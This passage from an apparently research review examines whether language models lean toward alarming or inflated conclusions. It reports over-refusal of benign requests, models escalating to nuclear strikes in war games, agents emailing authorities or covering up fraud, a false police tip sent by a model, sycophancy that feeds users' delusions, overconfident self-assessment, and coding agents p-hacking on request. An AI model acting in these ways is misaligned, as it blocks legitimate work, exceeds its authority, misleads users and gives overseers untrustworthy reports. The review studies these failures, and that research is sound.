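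Dahiya and colleagues suspect that the models learned from security texts full of vulnerable code, though they didn't test this. They were also promoting their own competing model, which they had trained to answer "benign" when unsure. Its published scores imply 7 false alarms and 12 misses. Even if their stake in that model makes them less reliable judges, the comparison suggests that training can push errors on this task toward either false alarms or misses.

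Some of the false alarms may occur because models give too little weight to safeguards. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a team of models that caught all 132 vulnerable samples but had a false-alarm rate of 90 percent for integer overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. In one case, a programmer had already fixed the flaw with a size check. The system still flagged the code because the arithmetic looked dangerous and it gave too little weight to the check.

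*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that on an established test that pairs vulnerable code with its repaired version, models rarely judge both correctly. This suggests that they distinguish the two versions poorly as well as flagging code too readily, so changing the threshold for flagging wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two 8-billion-parameter models caught most of the flaws in a set of 2,740 Java samples but also raised many false alarms.

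Flaws are rarer in practice than in these tests, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of reports. Two bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, now require proof with each report, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the field. Nobody has yet measured whether the rule helps.

### Refusals

A model that refuses a harmless request has treated it as dangerous. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model did this and how often it failed to block harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was cautious and DeepSeek-R1 7B permissive, while Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refused 41 percent of harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 12 percent of toxic ones. Qwen2.5 7B kept both rates below 1 percent, so reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other.

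The differences are just as large among newer models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign requests 92 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 42 percent of the time, though these figures come from only 12 prompts tried five times each. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6 percent of the whole set, benign or not. Framing strongly affected some models. One alternative framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's overall refusal rate from 0.6 to 87 percent.

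A refusal may come from a separate filter rather than from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) put 7,664 prompts to Claude Opus 5. A filter blocked 794 of them before they reached the model, including 517 of the 5,914 that outside labellers had called benign. The model refused another 790. Half of the refusals a user would have seen therefore came from the filter and are not evidence of how the model judges danger.

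Even a refusal mixes a judgement with a decision. The model may rate a request as probably harmless and still refuse it because misuse would be catastrophic. Larger decisions raise the same difficulty.

### Escalation in simulated conflicts

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play the governments of eight fictional nations. On each turn, a model chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, even when the simulation began without a conflict. GPT-4-Base, which had no post-training, was the most violent.

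Newer models have also acted aggressively in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered.

These games encourage escalation because the player receives a rival, a crisis and a list of weapons, and nothing real is at stake. Payne's results suggest that the set-up matters a great deal, because GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A model cast as a ruthless leader may also be playing the role well, in which case its choices are weak evidence of what it would advise a real government.

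It's also unclear what the correct move would have been, so nobody can calculate a signed error. The best available substitute is to compare models with people in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models, which are now old, broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. This is modest evidence of a lean toward drastic action, much weaker than a count of simulated nuclear strikes would suggest.

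### Reporting people to the authorities

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, described tests in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users and sometimes locked them out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police. But the tests gave the model the tools to do this and instructions to take initiative or act boldly.

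Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) varied such conditions systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* They staged misconduct for an agent to come across during another task, and counted how often it told outsiders without the user's knowledge. Rates differed widely between model families. Agents reported substantially more often when urged to act morally, and less often when given a more complex task, more tools or a detailed workflow. So the dramatic act results at least partly from how the scenarios are set up, since an agent with little else to do is more likely to report misconduct.

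A report of real misconduct isn't a false alarm, even if the agent had no authority to send it. To measure false alarms, researchers would need matched scenarios in which the suspicious records have an innocent explanation. For example, a payment might look like a bribe, but the contract would show that it was legitimate.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) raises a related objection to two tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which check whether a model will secretly send evidence of a crime to the authorities but don't specify whether it should. In the paper's own experiments, a company's interests conflicted with the law, and agents covered up fraud and violent crime. Agents can evidently also do far too little about a real danger.

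In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Fortune* covered the case that October, after Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

The incident shows that a model can take a dramatic step outside a test environment, but not how often this happens, or even that the model believed it had found a murderer. People are also especially likely to notice an error like a false murder tip.

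### Preferring the status quo

In ordinary policy advice, chatbots seem to lean away from drastic steps. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo published the evidence in *Environmental Research Communications*, and ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the design. The team wrote 24 policy dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality, and set each against harm to the climate that ranged from 1 to 100 percent. They presented each dilemma once as a proposal for a new policy and once as a question about an existing one.

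Across 28,800 answers, six chatbots supported a policy about 70 percent of the time if it already existed and 34 percent if it was new. In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already in force and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. Only 6.2 percent of the variation in the answers came from differences between chatbots, and two newer models followed the same pattern.

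In that example the chatbot rejects whatever the staffer suggests, so a habit of answering "no" would look the same as a preference for the status quo. An older experiment makes the habit a less likely explanation. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models chose among four ways of dividing a road-safety budget, with a different option as the status quo each time. They had no proposal to reject, but all five models still favoured whichever budget was current, though GPT-4o did so less than the others.

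The Waterloo result is good evidence against a general preference for bold action. It is weaker evidence against a lean toward alarm, because a chatbot that exaggerated the risks of every change would also recommend leaving things alone. The team also found no strong sign of a preference for leaving things alone in questions about recipes and home heating.

### When reasoning ends in drastic action

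An agent can reach a drastic conclusion through steps that each look reasonable. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 95 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, there is about a 60 percent chance that all ten are right. The agent may also have seen only some of the relevant files, or someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, says Claude should have a strong default toward conventional, expected behaviour. If its reasoning ends in serious conflict with values that most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. When Claude has grounds to depart from its instructions, it should prefer the mildest adequate response, such as raising a concern or declining to continue, over drastic action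 of its own.

The constitution is stricter still about reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. It says this could be justified in principle, but that Claude should basically rule it out for now because its judgement isn't yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm.

This advice raises the threshold for acting but does not change how Claude judges danger. Claude can still tell a user that the accounts look fraudulent and stop working on them. However, some real dangers will go unreported, and telling the user may achieve very little if the user is committing the fraud.

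## Claims about the importance of the user or the model

In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that long conversations with a chatbot had convinced a man named Allan Brooks that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. A *delusional spiral* is an episode like this, in which extended conversations leave a user very confident of something outlandish. Brooks came to suspect that the chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear, but kept spiralling anyway, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 delusional spirals by the end of 2025.

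A chatbot can exaggerate the importance of the user, as one did with Brooks, or the importance of AI and of itself. Most of the evidence that chatbots exaggerate the user's importance comes from conversations that went badly, which people are far more likely to report than conversations in which a chatbot called an idea ordinary.

### Chat logs from harmed users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), a Stanford-led team, collected 391,562 messages from 19 users for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain. Gemini 3 Flash read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fit. People also rated 20 messages for each code as a check.

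| Code for chatbot messages | Share of messages, averaged over users | Flagged messages in the check that most raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or the user's ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

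The paper reports markers of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of chatbot messages, although a chart caption gives the figure as more than 70 percent. The category is broad and includes restating what the user said, which doesn't necessarily exaggerate anything.

The grand-significance code is the closest to self-importance, but it is unreliable. People confirmed only 4 of the 13 flagged messages they checked. If that rate held across all the logs, the true share would be about 12 percent instead of 37.5 percent. With so few messages checked, it could be anywhere from 5 to 22 percent. There are real examples, such as a chatbot that compared a user to Einstein for supposedly inventing a way to travel faster than light.

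These figures can't be read as rates for ordinary use, because the team chose people who had suffered harm, recruited many of them through the support group, and left out logs that showed no delusions. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, now an old model. None of the codes records a chatbot dismissing a good idea or underrating a user, so the study documents large overestimates without showing how they compare with underestimates.

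Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same users' logs in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to ask whether the user or the chatbot drives a spiral. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely to do so, and the effect fades over time. Users strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but this effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker and lasted nearly twice as long. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message.

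The statistical model fitted clearly worse when the team removed the chatbot's effect on the user. But this evidence is based on timing, and an outside event that excited the user could produce a similar pattern. Because exaggeration persists within a conversation, exaggerations in the same conversation also don't count as independent errors.

### Testing chatbots with a simulated user

Researchers can avoid the recruitment problem by starting the conversations themselves. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model, Kimi K2, play a user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through the ordinary chat interface and through the API, the connection programmers use and nearly all automated tests rely on. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions,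 and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn and flattered the user more often than it pushed back.

The interface mattered almost as much as the model. ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. Testing only through the API would have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

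Results also changed over time. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from ChatGPT-5 through the API. In October, the same 14 opening prompts produced roughly the reverse ratio. A measured lean may therefore apply only to the version tested on that date, even if the model's name stays the same.

There were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The two graders also agreed only moderately. Every opening prompt involved conspiracies, mania or pseudoscience, so a chatbot that dismissed every idea would have done very well. A fuller test would include some users who had made real discoveries.

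### How true facts can mislead a rational user

It's tempting to blame spirals on gullible users or on chatbots that make things up. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model in which neither is necessary. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts at 50/50. In the model, vaccines are in fact safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to current belief. A user who is 70 percent sure of danger says "dangerous" 70 percent of the time.
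2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward safety and a 40 percent chance of pointing toward danger. (If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.)
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one gives whatever best supports the stated opinion, and may invent it.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability, but assumes that the chatbot picked at random.

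Each fact that points toward danger multiplies the user's odds on danger by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each fact that points toward safety divides them by 1.5. If the user starts at even odds, 12 more danger facts than safety facts will make them over 99 percent sure of the falsehood, an outcome the paper calls a catastrophic spiral.

The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10 percent of rounds caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

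Requiring the chatbot to mention only true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and some arithmetic shows why. When the user says "dangerous", an always-sycophantic chatbot needs just one of its two facts to point that way. The chance of this is 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent. When the user says "safe", the chatbot mentions a danger fact only if it has nothing else, and the chance of that is 0.4² = 16 percent. If q is the user's current belief in danger, the chance that the next fact points toward danger is

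0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

At q = 50 percent this comes to 40 percent, the same as with an impartial chatbot, but it passes 50 percent once q exceeds about 71 percent. If the user happens to start with three more danger facts than safety facts, their belief rises to 77 percent, and from there the true facts tend to push it further from the truth. With these numbers, about 15 percent of users end up in a catastrophic spiral given enough rounds, compared with under 1 percent for an impartial chatbot.

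The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot chose its facts at random, so the team also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often it is. Spirals became much rarer, but moderate sycophancy still caused some. Heavy sycophancy was easier to detect, and spirals became less frequent once the chatbot flattered in 60 percent of rounds or more. A chatbot limited to true facts misled this warned user more often than one that invented facts, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect. This fits the experience of Brooks, who suspected flattery but was misled anyway.

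Real users can ask a friend or consult a textbook, while the user in the model hears only from the chatbot. More importantly, the simulated chatbot would confirm a user's doubts about a discovery as readily as the user's hopes. The model therefore explains how a belief can diverge from the evidence, but not why so many spirals end in grand conclusions. To explain that, users would have to bring grand ideas more often than modest ones, or chatbots would have to support grand ideas more readily.

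### How highly models rate AI

Current models seem to overrate AI as a field, though by less than the headline figures suggest. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When asked for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas, the models included AI in 75 percent of their lists and usually put it first. Nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list, so this result can't show whether the models list it too often or too rarely.

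The other two tests compare estimates with official records. The models overestimated the pay for AI jobs in the United States by 11.0 percent on average and for closely matched other jobs by 3.5 percent. Changing only the title, from the matched job's to the AI job's, raised the estimate by 10.2 percent, but the recorded difference in pay was only 2.7 percent.

The pay records are a weak standard, however. They give the prevailing wage, an official benchmark for an occupation and area, not what the employer pays. If AI engineers earn more than others in the same official occupation, a model's accurate estimates of their pay will look biased.

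In the third test, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates particular college programmes awarded. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28 percent more than those for similar computing programmes. About a third of the true counts were zero, which makes percentages unstable. The gap fell to 15 percent among programmes with a record from the previous year. All 11 models overrated AI relative to the alternatives in both tests. This is fairly good evidence of a modest lean.

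Models can also favour AI on one kind of question and people on another. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found that eight models from 2024 all expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms. The models then saw ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and bet on which would do better next. The expert had the better record in half of the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm more often than on the expert. When predicting students' performance, they chose the algorithm 70 percent of the time.

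Judgments of writing lean clearly against AI. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 of Raymond Queneau's retellings of one short anecdote, each in a different style, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. People and 13 models then chose which passage better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the "human" and "AI" labels swapped.

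| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 49% |
| Correct | 48% | 30% |
| Swapped | 62% | 64% |

A label doesn't change the passage, so the shifts show a bias even though nobody can say which passage is better. The models' bias against AI writing was about two and a half times as large as people's, and it persisted when the label described the author as "an award-winning AI". The team ran these tests in spring 2025, and newer models may differ.

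### How well models judge their own success

Models overestimate most consistently when they predict whether a model will succeed at a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 difficult programming tasks. The same models estimated the chance of success at several points during the work, and again when reviewing the finished code.

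| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | Reviewing the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model to underestimate its success, and it did so at the three-quarter mark. Its estimates fell by similar amounts whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail, so the drops were not much use for predicting the outcome.

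All three average estimates in the reviews were well above 50 percent, so hedging toward 50 can't explain them. Hedging would also have produced estimates that were too high, since most attempts failed, but it wouldn't have pushed the averages past 50. The reviewers gave nearly the same estimates to successes and failures, so the balanced signed error, which weights the two groups equally, is roughly the average estimate minus 50, or about +23 points for GPT, +27 for Gemini and +11 for Claude.

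In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) removed the base-rate problem by offering each model a series of coding jobs chosen so that it could do half of them. The model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50 percent, even after it had seen several of its own failures, though some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to turn down more jobs. In a separate experiment with coding tasks from the same collection, each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the last, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

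Newer results are similar. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average 62 percent chance of solving the conjectures it had picked, but it solved only about a tenth of them. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. It solved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

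Models are also too optimistic about code that other models wrote, so their optimism need not come from self-importance. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than another model's, while Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. GPT's code did succeed more often, so part of each gap was justified. Kaddour and colleagues found overconfidence in every combination of rating model and coding model, and concluded that self-preference can't explain it.

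The wording of the question may also contribute. The questions in these studies are about the chance of success, and some models overestimate the probability of whatever outcome a question names. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs first, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. Asking some reviewers for the chance of *failure* instead would show how much of the remaining overconfidence comes from the wording.

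### Claims of an inner life

When a chatbot says that it has feelings, researchers can't calculate a signed error because there is no agreed correct answer. They can only measure how far the claim departs from a neutral position chosen in advance. If the neutral position is "nobody knows whether I have experiences", a flat assertion might score +2, "I probably do" +1, "I probably don't" −1 and a flat denial −2. Someone who took "probably not" as neutral would get a higher average from the same transcripts, so researchers should always report the neutral position with the result.

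Moore and colleagues named their code for such claims "misrepresents sentience", which assumes that the claims are false. Their count of these messages is one of their more reliable ones, and 18 of the 19 users received them. Researchers can check some of the claims in these messages, such as one chatbot's statement to its user, "This isn't standard AI behavior." Whether the conversation was unusual is a factual question, so that claim belongs on the ordinary self-importance scale.

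A chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, and 2.3 times as likely after a user treated it as a person. The 21.2 percent figure therefore partly reflects the users, all of whom had at some point described the chatbot as sentient.

Neither this study nor the benchmark behind Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues' audit has a category for denials. A chatbot that asserted an inner life in a fifth of its messages would get the same count whether it flatly denied having one in half of its messages or in none. It is therefore unknown whether models lean toward assertion or denial. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same question while posing as a user who hopes for a yes, one who hopes for a no and one who doesn't mind, and counting both kinds of answer.

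## Testing for sycophancy, storytelling and training as causes

Testers can also help explain a lean by posing as users with opposite expectations. A model that calls a harmless rash an emergency may do so for everyone or only for users who sound frightened. To find out, a tester presents each of a set of cases with known answers in three ways: neutrally, as a user who expects danger, and as a user who expects safety. The table shows average signed errors on the alarm scale for four invented models.

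| Invented model | Neutral request | User expects danger | User expects safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward alarm by itself | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Follows the user | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Does both | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Follows the user only toward danger | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The neutral column should be read first, because it shows how each model leans when the user signals no expectation. Averaging the other two columns would give the last model a lean of +0.25, although its errors balance out unless the user expects danger. A tester who posed only as users expecting safety would find no lean in the third model, because its own lean and the user's influence cancel out.

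Even a neutral user message can change a model's answers. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models of the GPT-4o generation for nine biases known from psychology, such as underestimating how long a task will take. Before each decision, the model received no extra user message, a neutral one, or one in which the user showed a bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B's average bias was 0.35 with no message, 0.44 with the neutral message and 0.40 with the biased one.

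A neutral message increased bias in seven of the eight models and reduced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama, the biased message produced less bias than the neutral one, but without the neutral message for comparison, Llama would have appeared to pick up the user's bias. These scores measure the strength of a bias but not its direction, so they can't show whether the models leaned toward dramatic conclusions. They do show that the neutral request should match the others in length and format.

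### Hostile and hopeful requests

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) comes closest to the full design. It uses summaries of four imaginary studies. The first found a real effect. The second found an apparent difference that was really due to response length. The third had enough data to show that there was no effect, and the fourth had too little data to tell.

Balani and Panda gave a model each summary with one of four requests. The neutral request was for a balanced description, and the honest one was to say plainly if the results were weak. The hostile request was to look only for weaknesses, and the hopeful one was to search for any positive signal and make a persuasive case. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times and used a model judge, which was given the correct interpretation, to decide whether each report reached a wrong conclusion.

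| Wrong conclusions out of 30 | Neutral | Honest | Hostile | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 | 0 | 29 | 1 |
| Difference due to response length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Too little data to tell | 1 | 4 | 21 | 30 |

Only 1 of the 120 reports written under the neutral request was wrong, so the model showed no lean of its own here. Nearly all the errors came from the hostile and hopeful requests.

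Under the hostile request, the model was wrongly sceptical of the real effect in 97 percent of reports. It called the result suspect because of the sample size, or because the effects were similar across all the tasks, but it didn't claim that the effect was absent. Balani and Panda say that two combinations account for nearly all the wrong conclusions, but the hostile request also caused 21 of the 88 when there was too little data.

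When the request was hopeful but there was too little data, all 30 reports were wrong, mostly because they were too confident that there was *no* effect. That error favored the less dramatic conclusion and went against the user's wishes. A separate check flagged only 5 of all 480 reports for making results look better than they were. Some of the 30 errors are also a matter of fine wording, since the model usually mentioned the small sample but called the result a credible null (a finding of no effect).

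In this test, a user could easily push the model toward doubt but hardly ever toward an exaggerated discovery. If a discovery is the more dramatic conclusion, this counts against the hypothesis. But the two requests weren't equally forceful. The hostile one told the model to focus exclusively on flaws, so a one-sided report partly reflected the instructions. The hopeful one asked for an "evidence based" case, so the model could still report that the evidence was weak.

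Balani and Panda also conclude that a flaw in the data protects the model against pressure, because it never went wrong when response length explained the difference. A simpler explanation for the hostile request is that a sceptical verdict on that study is correct, so a push toward scepticism couldn't cause an error. The hopeful request could have caused one and didn't, but the failed check was stated outright in the summary, which made the right answer easy to find.

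### How far to trust these figures

The paper doesn't name the model it tested or the judge, so readers can't tell whether the results apply to a current model or whether the judge and the tested model came from the same family.

The judge also seems to have misapplied its second label, "tone only", which was meant for reports that reached essentially the right conclusion in slanted language. It gave this label to at least 81 of the 88 reports with wrong conclusions. That makes the paper's figures on tone hard to interpret and casts some doubt on the other label too. Balani and Panda report no comparison with human raters, which would have taken fairly little work for 480 short reports.

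The 480 reports are also weaker evidence than 480 independent reports would be, because they respond to only 16 prompts about four summaries. The significance tests nevertheless treat every report as independent. Using thirty different summaries per combination, each once, would have required the same number of reports and supported a much more general conclusion.

### Agents asked for a particular result

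An agent that runs its own analysis has more ways to please the user than a model that only describes results. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested whether two coding agents would p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Over 640 sessions, they gave the agents data from four political science studies that had found little or no effect, and put them under increasing pressure to find one.

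According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling such requests scientific misconduct. But when a prompt described searching through analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents searched and reported inflated results, so their resistance depended heavily on how the user described the task. The inflation was greater where the research design left more choices open. Because every study had found roughly no effect, this experiment can't show whether the agents would have hidden a real effect as readily.

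*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, examined an agent's estimates separately from its verdict. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent ran the test 20 times with a neutral prompt, 20 times with a prompt that gave it a strong belief that immigration reduces support, and 20 times with an instruction to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

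| Runs out of 20 that supported the hypothesis | Neutral | Given the belief | Told to select fitting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The belief made little difference, and the changes of one and three runs could easily be chance. The instruction to select greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts but had little effect on its analysis. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19 to 26 percent, and Codex's share barely changed. Checking Claude Code's regressions would have revealed few problems, even though its conclusions would have made the evidence seem overwhelming to someone who read nothing else.

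Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing rules for what would count as support. Claude Code's plans stated such a rule in advance in 11 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt, compared with 8 of 20 when it had to select. Missing rules can't fully explain the change, though, because none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule supported the hypothesis, while the published counts imply that at least 6 of the 8 selecting runs with a rule did. In its conclusions, Claude Code quoted such a rule in only 2 of the 20 selecting runs, compared with 10 of the neutral runs. Writing down a rule evidently doesn't help much if the agent can ignore it later, so a person or a separate program should apply the rule to the estimates.

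In the neutral condition, both agents supported the hypothesis about as often as human teams had (8 of 72). This is some evidence that the agents had no strong lean, though nobody knows the right answer. The study also didn't test the opposite instruction, so it doesn't show whether Claude Code would have selected results against the hypothesis just as readily.

Gunsilius and colleagues reversed the request, using data on the same question. They had GPT-6-Luna write as if for a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding". In 13 of 20 runs, the model led with the same result, which was awkward for the think tank: countries with more immigrants showed less support for government help for the unemployed. Given a matching anti-immigration request, the model led with that result in 11 of 20 runs.

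The client's politics had little effect, but GPT-6-Luna favored strong results whether or not the client would like them. In its first analysis for the think tank, the agent compared six outcomes and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate". When the team reran it on parts of the data, it made the same choice in 79 of 500 reruns where the result looked at least as strong and in 32 of 500 where it didn't. The agent did lean toward striking findings, but the user had asked for one.

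### Different kinds of sycophancy

These experiments mostly test agreement with a user's view, which is only one form of sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission or tone. The table shows how many papers covered each combination. Some papers covered several.

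| | Factual claims | Opinions and values | The user's abilities and character | The user's emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

When a model defers to a user's position, its answer can become more or less dramatic, depending on what the user believes. It may give a worried user a false alarm, or falsely reassure a user who insists that a lump is nothing. Praise for the user's abilities can only push the answer toward making the user seem more important, and it may also make their ideas seem more novel than they are. Such praise is the form of sycophancy most relevant to dramatic conclusions, but researchers have studied it much less than agreement with users' factual claims.

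A model's score on one kind of sycophancy may also be a poor guide to its score on another. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tested whether models give in to factual objections, and the least on one that tested validation in personal advice. They also describe research in which agreement and praise were separable inside models, so researchers could increase or reduce one without the other. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94 percent called sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about whether softened criticism and a deferential tone should count as sycophancy.

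Sycophancy also varies by topic. In a study of personal guidance quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations with Claude. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It flagged sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

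These rates may partly reflect what users say about spirituality rather than how Claude treats the subject. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found almost no sycophancy when users put a claim to a model as a question. When users expressed the same claim in some other way, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher. If people discussing spirituality state beliefs more often than they ask questions, that could explain part of Anthropic's result. A test made up entirely of questions would also miss most of the sycophancy.

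Anthropic's criteria cover sycophancy but not excessive harshness. A conversation in which Claude was needlessly harsh about a good idea would count as free of sycophancy, so the 9 percent figure can't show whether Claude's errors lean toward praise overall.

### Retelling stories

Narrative bias is a preference for the conclusion that makes the better story over the one the evidence best supports. Unlike sycophancy, which requires a user to please, it could appear even when the user has no opinion. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that models absorb patterns of tension and resolution from human writing, partly on the grounds that models for images and text learn better from real documents than from artificial pairs of pictures and captions. But this shows only that human documents are good training material, and a model that learned a great deal from thrillers could still read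 a security log accurately.

A more direct test is a *transmission chain*, in which one person reads a text and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, reports that people pass on negative information more readily than positive, and that language models show many of the same biases when they summarise the same material. The evidence on models comes from a 2023 experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, in which a now obsolete model tended to keep the threatening and negative parts of stories.

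This kind of selection can make a text more alarming without adding any false statements. Suppose a report contains 100 pieces of bad news and 100 of good news, and each retelling keeps 60 percent of the bad and 40 percent of the good. After one retelling, 60 bad pieces and 40 good ones remain. After five, about 8 bad pieces and 1 good one remain. Checking each remaining sentence against the report would reveal no errors, so a scorer has to compare the whole text with the original.

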